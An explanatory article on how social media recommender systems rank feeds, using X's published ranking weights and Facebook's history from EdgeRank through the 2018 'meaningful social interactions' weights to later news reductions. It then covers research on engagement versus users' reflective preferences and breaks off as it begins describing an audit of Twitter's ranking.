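# Recommender systems and user preferences: how feed ranking influences people, with Facebook's news feed as the case

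## What a recommender system does

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond to them. The items can be films, songs or shoes. On social media they are mostly other people's posts, which the system arranges into a feed, the scrolling list a user sees on opening the app. Amazon had the first widely known recommender system on the web in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made such systems central to their products only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Facebook called its feed the News Feed until 2022 and now calls it Feed.

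A platform has to select posts because people don't have time to read everything. Most Facebook users have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, according to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Instagram reported that its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. The order of the posts therefore largely determines which ones people see, and any order follows a rule. Eckles pointed out that even sorting friends' posts by time is an algorithm in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021), written testimony for a US Senate subcommittee.

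### From the stock of posts to a feed

A recommender system starts by gathering the posts a user could see. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, explains how this works for the part of Feed that comes from a user's own connections. Facebook collects posts from friends, from groups the user has joined and from Pages (the public profiles of businesses, media and public figures), and leaves out posts flagged for breaking its rules. A second system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, draws on public posts, including posts from Pages and groups the user does not follow.

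A fast, crude model next picks out a manageable number of candidates, and only these reach the more careful models. This step is needed because the largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, and no single ranking model can assess them all each time someone opens the app (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026, *Agentic AI*). Facebook keeps about 500 posts from a user's connections. X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its code, so outsiders know its system better than most. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the 2023 version, which gathered roughly 1,500 candidates per request. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the 2025 version, which gathered about 1,700.

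Those models estimate, for each remaining candidate, the probability *p* that this user will take each of several actions, such as liking the post, commenting on it, sharing it or watching its video for a long time. A *p* of 0.02 for commenting means that the model predicts two comments for every hundred times such a post is shown to such a user. Recorded behaviour of this kind (clicks, likes, comments, shares, time spent) is called engagement. Facebook runs more than 100 prediction models, and not all of them predict engagement. For example, Meta surveys users on whether a post was worth their time and trains models to predict the answers.

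The system then has to turn many predictions into one number per post. The usual method multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each numbered term stands for one action. This method, called engagement-based ranking, puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Weights can be negative, so a high predicted chance that the user will hide a post or unfollow its author lowers the post's score.

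Li and Gao make a useful distinction between the formula's probabilities and its weights. The probabilities are forecasts that can be right or wrong, while the weights express how much the platform values each reaction, which data can't settle. X's 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply weight cut to 5.0. The table applies both reply weights to two made-up posts, with the other two weights left at their 2023 values.

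| Post | *p* of like | *p* of repost | *p* of reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.194 | 0.185 |
| Question to followers | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.120 |

Switching from the old weight to the new one moves the photo above the question, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. Because the order depends on the weights, published code can reveal less than it seems to. In the 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer studied, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero because X set the real values elsewhere. A reader could learn which reactions the system predicted but not how it weighted them.

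Managers sometimes choose a company's weights themselves, Eckles writes, but often they test different weights on different groups of users and compare the results on measures they care about, such as how many days people log in, how much they post, how they answer surveys and how much advertising revenue they bring in. Ranking directly for those goals is nearly impossible, because they describe a user's behaviour over time rather than a reaction to one post, and because even 100 posts can be arranged in more than 10¹⁵⁶ orders. Recommender systems therefore score each post separately instead.

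Narayanan calls engagement prediction the core of the algorithm, while Eckles told senators that established platforms typically do more than maximise short-run engagement. Both can be true, because the algorithm predicts what a user will do in the next moments and the people who tune its weights look at results over a longer period. Neither the predictions nor those results necessarily match what users want.

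After scoring posts, platforms apply rules for variety, because a user who often responds to one friend would otherwise get a screen full of that friend's posts. Facebook's rules make it less likely that several posts from the same group or Page appear in a row. At this stage, Meta also removes a post or ranks it lower if its models predict that the post is objectionable under the company's guidelines. Facebook adds recommended posts near the end of the process and advertisements last.

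Bekavac and Mayer traced one kind of post through X's 2025 code: a reply by a user with a blue checkmark, offered to someone who does not follow that user. The system drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or if the viewer has already seen it. A model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the weighted sum of these predictions is the base score. The code multiplies that score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the base score. These are default settings, which X can override in live use. As a result, the reply may rank below a post with a lower base score from an account the viewer follows.

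### Where the predictions come from

The models learn from records of what the platform showed people and what those people did next. In effect, they estimate how similar users have responded to similar posts. Similarity can be based on whom people follow, or on their age, language and location, but past behaviour soon outweighs the rest because there is so much of it. Narayanan gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years. If the videos average 20 seconds and the person skips half of them, the platform will have a record of their responses to over half a million videos.

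A model can use such records to work out tastes that nobody has described to it. Suppose some people like funny videos, some like informative ones and some like both. An algorithm can take a table of who liked what and find two hidden qualities that reproduce it, without being given the labels "funny" or "informative". Current systems often do something similar on a much larger scale. They assign each user and post a position in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so that a short distance between a user and a post suggests a good match.

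Recommender systems match posts to users less well than their commercial success might suggest. Narayanan reported in 2023 that users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. He attributes this to individuals being hard to predict, and thinks the systems are far better at finding posts that will appeal to many people or to a particular niche.

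A recommender system helps produce its own training data, because a platform records responses only to posts it has shown. If a model wrongly predicts from a few early skips that a user dislikes gardening, the user sees no more gardening posts and can't click on one that would correct the mistake. Position also distorts the data. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the tenth.

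Engineers can partly remedy this by adding a little random noise to the scores, which Eckles notes makes the later data more useful, or by deliberately showing a user something unfamiliar to see how they respond. TikTok is known for relying heavily on the second practice, called exploration. Exploration improves the system's estimate of the user's interests, but Narayanan remarks that it may also lead the user to acquire new ones. An engineer cannot tell from the click alone whether the user already had the interest or has just acquired it.

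### Three kinds of feed

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The user controls what appears by following and unfollowing accounts, and a post reaches only its author's followers.

Adding a reshare button makes the feed network-based. Followers can pass a post on to their own followers, so it can travel from person to person far beyond the author's audience. Twitter used almost exactly this model until 2016, showing posts in chronological order. People who want to go back to a "chronological feed" usually mean this version, including reshares.

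In a fully recommended feed, the accounts a user follows have little or no effect on what the user sees. The system can choose from everything on the platform, and it uses predicted engagement to decide who sees each post. TikTok's main page, For You, is the closest example. Authors lose some control because a large following no longer guarantees readers, and they can suddenly lose their audience when the algorithm changes.

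Real platforms mix the three. Facebook's main feed combines ranked posts from friends and followed accounts, including reshares, with recommended posts from elsewhere. Users can switch to a "Following" view, which puts the newest posts first and leaves out recommendations. Researchers who compare "the algorithm" with "a chronological feed" may therefore be changing both the order of the posts and the pool they come from.

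What people end up seeing depends on their behavior as well as the kind of feed. Narayanan argues that most outcomes like hostility on Twitter emerge from users and the algorithm together, as users and authors adapt to the design and designers adapt to them. He objects to blaming the hostility solely on negative users or solely on an algorithm that rewards negativity. The results can be hard to foresee, as one of his simulations shows. In a simple model of a network, making people 10% less likely to see a post barely changed how far it spread, but a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold, because too few people passed it on to keep it spreading.

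Eckles gives the example of a relative who posts about family, fishing and a good deal of politics that you cannot stand. A ranking system predicts that you will ignore most of the political posts and shows you only a few. A chronological feed would show you all of them, but you might then unfollow the relative and end up seeing fewer opposing views than the ranking system had been giving you. In that case, comparing the two feeds only on the first day would wrongly suggest that the ranking system shelters you from opposing views.

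### Experiments and effect sizes

So neither reading the code nor watching users is enough to establish what a feed does to people. Comparing people who use different feeds is not enough either, because those who switch to the chronological view may be more interested in news, or more annoyed with Facebook, than those who do not. Any difference in their opinions might have existed before they switched.

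A randomised experiment deals with this problem by randomly assigning some users to the altered feed and leaving the others, the control group, with the usual one. In a large enough sample, the two groups will be nearly alike in age, politics, temperament and all other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between their averages is then the effect of the feed, plus or minus chance variation. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of plausible values around the estimate. If the range includes zero, the experiment has not shown an effect, and it has ruled out a large one only if the range is also narrow.

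Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook randomly assigned over a million Americans to a ranking that boosted serious news from established outlets. According to a preliminary analysis, the change increased political knowledge, altered some policy preferences and raised turnout. Eckles cites this as evidence that ranking can matter, but adds that the new ranking affected only a small share of posts and that the comparison was with Facebook's usual feed, so the trial provides little evidence of how that feed compares with a chronological one. A/B tests are also limited because they change the feed for only some users, while everyone else, including the people who write the posts, carries on as before. If a platform changed the feed for everybody, people would start writing posts to suit the new rules, and the result could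 be different.

The studies measure different things, from warmth towards a political party to symptoms of depression, each on its own scale. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another on that scale:

effect size = (average with the altered feed − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

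Height can illustrate how small an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is. The standard deviation of men's height within a country is around 7 centimetres. If every man in one of two similar groups wore insoles 7 millimetres thick, that group's average height would rise by 0.1 standard deviations, which nobody would notice across a room. If you picked one man at random from each group, the one with insoles would be taller about 53 times in 100, instead of the 50 expected by chance.

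The same insoles make a bigger difference at the extremes. They raise the share of men standing more than 14 centimetres above the original average from about 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of roughly a quarter. On a platform with more than 2 billion users, a similar shift could involve many millions of people. But this calculation applies only if everyone moves by the same amount, as men with identical insoles do. An average effect of 0.1 could also come from a large change in a few people and none in the rest.

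## How Facebook ranks its feed

Facebook launched the News Feed in September 2006. Until then, people had to visit each friend's profile to see what that friend was doing. The feed gathered that activity into a single list. Many users hated it, and some called the product manager, Ruchi Sanghvi, the devil, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016).

In the early days, employees adjusted the order of the feed by hand. Chris Cox, a Facebook vice president, later described this as "turning knobs", for instance to show photos a little more. According to *EdgeRank Is Dead*, an August 2013 article in the trade publication MarTech, Cox and a co-worker made these adjustments in response to user feedback, often angry emails. Facebook has since changed the goal of the ranking several times.

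### EdgeRank

In November 2007 Facebook let businesses and organisations create Pages, which added many more posts to the supply. The company then replaced the knobs with a formula called EdgeRank. It had three ingredients: affinity, weight and decay. Narayanan describes the version of 2010 in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and in simplified form it looks like this:

priority = affinity × weight ÷ age

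Affinity was an estimate of how much the user wanted to see updates from the person who posted. Engineers wrote the rule for it by hand, using factors such as whether the two had interacted recently. Weight depended on the type of item. Photos counted for more than text because engineers expected people to find them more engaging. Decay came from dividing by the post's age, so a post sank as it got older.

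Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a close friend (affinity 0.9) posted a photo (weight 2) six hours ago, and an acquaintance (affinity 0.2) posted a line of text (weight 1) one hour ago. The photo scores 0.9 × 2 ÷ 6 = 0.30 and the text scores 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.20, so the photo comes first although it is five hours older. The feed was therefore in roughly reverse chronological order, with photos and close friends' posts moved up.

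### Machine-learned ranking

Around the start of 2011, Facebook began to replace EdgeRank with machine learning. Lars Backstrom, who managed the engineers working on ranking, told MarTech that the model contained as many as 100,000 weights by 2013. The model learned these weights from users' past behaviour, whereas engineers had chosen EdgeRank's handful of weights.

Backstrom explained that for every story, the system estimated how likely the user was to like it and how likely they were to hide it, then used those estimates to determine whether showing it would be a net positive. A typical user had about 1,500 stories waiting at each visit. If Facebook showed a post to 100 users and only a couple of them interacted with it, the post might not appear in anyone else's feed. A post's age mattered less than before, because Facebook had just begun giving older posts another chance to appear if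 the user had missed them and other people were still responding.

Under EdgeRank, an engineer who believed that photos were engaging could give them more weight in the formula for every user. A machine-learning model can learn that one user responds to photos and another to links, so engineers no longer have to decide which posts people like. They still have to decide which responses to predict and how much each should count, and Facebook revised those choices in 2018.

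### The turn to "meaningful social interactions"

Most of what outsiders know about the 2018 change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress in 2021. The documents show that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article. The number of original posts, such as a photo with a few words, had been falling for years. Facebook's teams never fully worked out why, but they concluded that video and other professionally made material was probably part of the problem.

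On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in the announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), that the feed already considered how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post, and would now also predict which posts a user would want to discuss with friends. According to Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018), the company would judge its success less by time spent and more by engagement such as comments.

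Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people. The internal documents also give a commercial reason, which was to reverse the decline in comments and get people posting again. The public reason could still have been sincere. In a training video, one employee mentioned an ethical duty as well as the business reasons, and linked the two by saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

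Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and assigned points to each kind of interaction. The table shows the points for the first half of 2018. They come from an internal note of December 2017 that Metz described in the CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad, angry), or reshare without added text | 5 |
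| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant at least five distinct tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also qualified if it contained a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz put an event reply at 30 points instead of 15 but agree on the rest. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor based on how close the people were. The factor was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

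According to Narayanan, Facebook used these points as weights in its engagement-based ranking, then adjusted each post's score for how close the user was to the post's author. He pieced this together from the leaked documents and Facebook's own descriptions. Without the adjustment, two made-up posts would score as follows.

| Post | *p* of like | *p* of reaction | *p* of significant comment | Score |
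|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.25 |

Post A gets 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.60. Post B gets 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.25. Post B ranks higher, with about twice the score, even though the user is four times as likely to like post A. Nearly three-quarters of B's score comes from comments, although the model predicts only a 3% chance of one. An angry comment counts as much as a kind one if it is long enough.

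The adjustment for closeness can reverse the order. Suppose A comes from a friend and keeps its full score. If B comes from a fellow member of a group, its score drops to 0.625 and it still ranks just ahead of A. If B comes from a stranger, its score drops to 0.375 and A ranks first. Narayanan points out that a system designed only to predict engagement would not need this adjustment, because the model could learn whether a user responds more to friends. He concludes that Facebook was deliberately favouring friends and family, accepting some loss of short-term engagement in the hope of a long-term benefit that the algorithm couldn't measure.

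### Where the weights came from

Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. Metz reports that the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the kind of interaction, which supported the multipliers for closeness. Many put little value on having a post reshared, because they saw that as between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave the full 30 points to a reshare with a few words of comment.

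The company also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. From the results, it predicted how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting, so a comment could get a high weight because it encouraged the author to post again, even if readers didn't enjoy the post or the comment.

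Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys seemed quite limited because the note does not mention asking people about what the posts or comments said. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant internal and external research had gone into the measure and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before the launch. She also denied that it was a "sea change", since Facebook already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking.

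By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests from August 2018 found that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The evidence on time spent is mixed. Facebook said in January 2018 that changes to the feed had already cut time on the site by roughly 5%, according to Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018), and Hagey and Horwitz also describe a decline. But a November 2019 research note cited by Metz lists time spent looking at feeds among the things that rose during 2018. These accounts may be using different measures, because people also spend time on Facebook outside the feed.

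In April 2018 Facebook found that the new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had chosen 11 countries where it would mix more video into the feed. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that maximising MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

### What Facebook's researchers warned of

When Facebook decided to count a reaction as five likes, one employee asked whether the feed would then show more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a *Washington Post* story based on the leaked documents, reports that the company's data scientists confirmed part of that worry in 2019, when they found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Other researchers at the company found that misinformation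 and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

In November 2018 a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of other popular publishers. The researcher warned that Facebook was giving publishers a financial incentive to provoke people. Political parties in several countries told Facebook that they had already become more negative in response to the ranking change.

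These findings support the charge that the weights favoured angry material, but most of them are correlations. An upsetting news story may attract both clicks and negative comments under any ranking. The publishers who complained had also lost readers, which gave them a reason to blame the algorithm. The documents don't show how much more hostile the new weights made the feed.

Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", that raised a different problem. The presenter accepted that people prefer ranked feeds and that use drops immediately when Facebook switches ranking off. But the presenter argued that a good ranking system hides posts from people a user has little in common with, so users have little reason not to accept them as friends. Friend lists then fill up with near-strangers,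 and people share fewer personal things. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, ranking contributed to the decline in personal posts that the 2018 change aimed to reverse.

### What the company changed

Facebook gradually reduced how much an angry reaction counted in its feed ranking. In December 2019, every reaction emoji still had the same weight. By September 2020, the company had cut the angry emoji's weight to 1.5 points and planned to reduce it to zero around 1 October, Metz reports. Staff had also considered 0.5 and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

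In the example above, suppose every predicted reaction to post B is an angry one. Cutting anger from 5 points to 1.5 lowers B's score from 1.25 to 1.04, and cutting it to zero lowers the score to 0.95. B still ranks above A because people who are angry enough to click the emoji often write comments too, and comments still count for 30 points. Across the platform, however, the cut had a visible effect. According to Nieman Lab, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

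In 2020 the company also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but left the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this backfired by giving posts that provoke arguments an even greater advantage. The leaked documents don't show whether this happened, as few of them date from after mid-2020.

Another proposal concerned "downstream MSI", a part of the system that raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user might therefore see a post mainly because of what other people were expected to do with it. Early tests showed that weakening this factor reduced the spread of false content about civic matters and health, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook made the change for those two subjects.

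Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it had "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", Hagey and Horwitz report. The company had adopted MSI to improve people's experience, but a material loss of MSI could now rule out a change with the same aim.

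Some remedies applied only to countries at risk of violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the leaked documents, describes a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Facebook limited how fast posts could spread by resharing for one group of users, limited how many times a post could pass from person to person for a second, and removed downstream MSI for shares from the feed ranking for a third. Each of these groups and the control group contained 1% of users. The researchers wanted to find out which change best reduced inflammatory posts, so that Facebook could use it in a crisis. Facebook also took temporary emergency measures around the US election of November 2020.

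Lowering the score of a bad post did not always work either. Facebook could halve the score, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. The actual system must have contained more than the simple formula above, which cannot produce a score near a billion with a maximum of 30 points per interaction and probabilities no higher than 1.

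In early 2021 Facebook trained a model on survey answers to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". According to Narayanan, the first version pushed objectionable posts down, but people opened the app less often, so the company released a weaker version. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

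### Facebook's reply

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, responded to the *Journal*'s series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He accepted that the company should be held to account but accused the paper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders and staff. Facebook made its argument more fully in a memo to employees, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, shortly before Haugen appeared on television.

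According to the memo, research on well-being had largely driven the 2018 change, and Facebook had kept refining the ranking since. Polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and it has fallen in several countries where many people use social media. Misinformation also circulates on messaging services that have no ranking, such as WhatsApp. The memo put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at about 0.05%.

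These are good arguments against the idea that Facebook is the main cause of political division. They don't settle whether the 2018 weights gave angry and misleading posts a wider audience, which was the narrower question the company's researchers had raised. The memo partly conceded that they did, saying the change made people more likely to come across a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. Backstrom, by then a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

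### The feed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2023 Meta began publishing much more about how its ranking works. *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) lists the categories that contain the vast majority of the signals (pieces of data) used to rank posts from a user's own connections, and indicates how often the system uses them. Meta discloses less about how it detects harmful posts, because people could use that information to evade detection.

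Meta now sorts its predictions into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable to the user. The top group includes the chance that the user will "meaningfully interact" with a post through some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time on it. It also includes how long the user will watch a video, even though Facebook had played down time spent in 2018. Another prediction in this group is how many more comments a post will attract if the user comments on or shares it, which resembles the downstream factor that caused trouble in 2020. The second group includes whether the user will find the post "worth your time".

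In 2018 a predicted angry reaction added five times as much to a post's score as a predicted like. Meta now uses the same prediction to reduce a post's distribution. The company doesn't publish its current weights, so nobody outside it could repeat the calculation for posts A and B with today's numbers. Meta lists the predictions alphabetically within each group and says their influence varies with the person and the post.

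Many of the predictions in the June 2026 version concern users who take no action on a post. Meta estimates how likely a user is to scroll past a post, based partly on how often they scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the previous seven days. Other models predict whether a user will open a post in full screen, look at the list of people who liked it, or follow a link and stay on the linked site. For posts from friends and other connections, one signal is how much the user has searched for the person who posted.

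Facebook's aim has also changed since 2018, when it wanted to show people more from their friends and family. Meta now says it aims to show posts that users find valuable, whether they come from existing connections or from people a user may not yet know. In 2023, Narayanan described Facebook as in the middle of a shift from a feed based on the user's network to one based on the algorithm, under pressure from TikTok's success. Since October 2026, users have been able to tell the system in plain language what they want to see, as Hutchinson reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026).

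### News and politics

Facebook has reversed its treatment of news more than once. In December 2013 it began ranking high-quality articles slightly higher and meme photos lower (*Helping You Find More News to Talk About*, 2013). In 2018 it began showing less news. Mosseri explained that space in the feed is limited, so showing more posts from friends and family meant showing fewer from publishers and businesses (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2018).

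A larger reduction followed in 2021, when Facebook began showing civic and political posts less often and stopped recommending political groups. It closed its separate News tab in 2024. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) measured what happened to 40 American news organisations. They collected about 5.2 million posts from January 2016 to February 2025 and almost 7.9 billion reactions to them. For comparison, they used 21 large Pages unrelated to news, including those of restaurant chains, shops, sports leagues and streaming services.

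Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to non-news Pages rose by 78%. The drop in news was far larger than those after the better-known changes of 2018 and 2020, and low-quality outlets lost the most.

Reactions are only a stand-in for how many people saw a post, although the researchers checked them against view counts. The news organisations kept posting, visits to the websites of those the researchers could check stayed fairly stable, and other social media platforms showed no similar decline. This makes it less likely that publishers had given up on Facebook or that people had lost interest in news. The comparison group is small and consists of big brands, so the size of its increase may not hold for other Pages. Still, reactions to news collapsed while those to sports and shops rose, which is hard to explain unless Facebook was showing people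 less news.

In January 2025 Meta ended its policy of ranking civic content lower and relaxed its moderation rules. Reactions to news rose, especially for low-quality outlets, though the data cover only the first few weeks afterward. Meta's ranking models still predict whether a user will find a news article informative. The company says it continues to test how it shows political content, to make the feed more personal.

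## Engagement and what users want

Ranking by engagement assumes that what people do shows what they want. Economists call this revealed preference. By that standard, a user who watches ten cooking videos in a row wants cooking videos. A reflective preference is what people say they want to see after thinking about it. The next morning, the same user might say that two videos would have been enough.

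Neither is the same as the person's good, meaning whatever makes their life go better. Someone could think carefully, ask for a feed full of miracle cures, and be worse off for getting it. Most of the studies below record only what people did and what they said they wanted. A feed that shows people posts they say they don't want has failed them in one respect, but may or may not have harmed them.

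*The case against Meta*, a Slow Boring newsletter essay, cites the technology writer Ben Thompson, who found Instagram's recommended videos, called Reels, so absorbing that friends' posts seemed boring in comparison, yet felt guilty about watching them. The essay treats the guilt as the better guide to what he wants. It argues by analogy that people who say they want to stop snacking mean it, and that they deceive themselves later when they reach for the chips at a party. It attributes the opposite view to Silicon Valley executives, that the snacking shows what people really want and the resolution to stop is hollow.

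### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can misjudge what its users want even if it cares only about making them happy. They imagine a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after noticing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

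The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a deliberating self. Each post has an average value *v* to the deliberating self, but reading it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. After each post, there is a probability *q* that the deliberating self still has something to gain by staying. Once it has nothing left to gain, the user still gives up *W* for each further post.

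Each post also has a probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, a quality Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". When a post catches it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The deliberating self can end the session only when a post fails to catch the impulsive one. But it decides whether to open the app, and it knows how sessions usually go.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user gains *v* − *W* per post, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps scrolling, for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives:

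posts per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* lengthens the session and lowers its net value. If *W* is 1, *v* is 3 and *q* is 0.9, the deliberating self wants ten posts on average and gains 2 from each.

| Chance that a post catches the impulsive self (*p*) | Posts per session | Net value to the deliberating self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
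| 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform can measure the middle column but not the last one. As it tests increasingly moreish posts, engagement climbs until the user suddenly quits. The longest possible session, 30 posts, comes just before that point and leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. As long as a visit has positive net value for the user, the platform can trade that value for a longer visit.

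Longer sessions can also benefit users. If the platform finds posts that hold the deliberating self's interest, raising *q* to 0.95 while *p* stays at zero, the session grows to 20 posts and its net value doubles to 40. If the platform instead raises *p* to about 0.91, the session is also 20 posts long, but its net value is 10. An A/B test that measures only session length would show the same result for both changes.

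Appeals to impulse are not always harmful in the model. A funnier video may be harder to put down and more worth watching. If *v* in the example rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises, net value climbs from 20 to nearly 25 before it falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value when no posts are very moreish and all are about equally valuable. They also show that maximising engagement can fail to maximise value even when impulse plays no part. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps a user on the site longer than one short video that answers the question.

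The model assumes that the deliberating self's preferences are the user's actual ones. The executives in the Slow Boring essay would reject that assumption. The value of *p* on any real platform also can't be determined from the model.

### How much use comes from lack of self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much people overuse their apps by their own standards. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

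A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each of these apps. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not immediately override them. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature, which they would have no reason to do if their scrolling reflected exactly what they wanted.

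In a separate random assignment, some participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. This suggests that use is partly habit, so scrolling today leads to more later.

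The researchers combined the two results in an economic model. They assumed that the limits removed the self-control problem completely, which puts its direct effect at 22 minutes a day. Habit magnifies the effect, because each day's excess adds to the next day's use. The model predicts that in the long run, people with no self-control problems would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, a reduction of 31%.

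The researchers measured the 16%, but the 31% depends on their model's assumptions about how habits build up and fade. Participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their own ideal, which probably increased the effect. But the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the US population. The experiment did not vary the ranking, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes comes from the feed's algorithm and how much from notifications, friends or boredom. The label "social media" is also loose, since the apps it covers include web browsers.

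People differ a great deal. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the effect at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

The apps still have value to people who overuse them. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost American users around $20 billion a year in lost value, whereas estimates of the value individual platforms provide range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. This fits the middle rows of the table, where users stay too long but still benefit overall.

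### The audit of Twitter's ranking

If a feed appeals to impulse, it should pick posts that people would not choose deliberately. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

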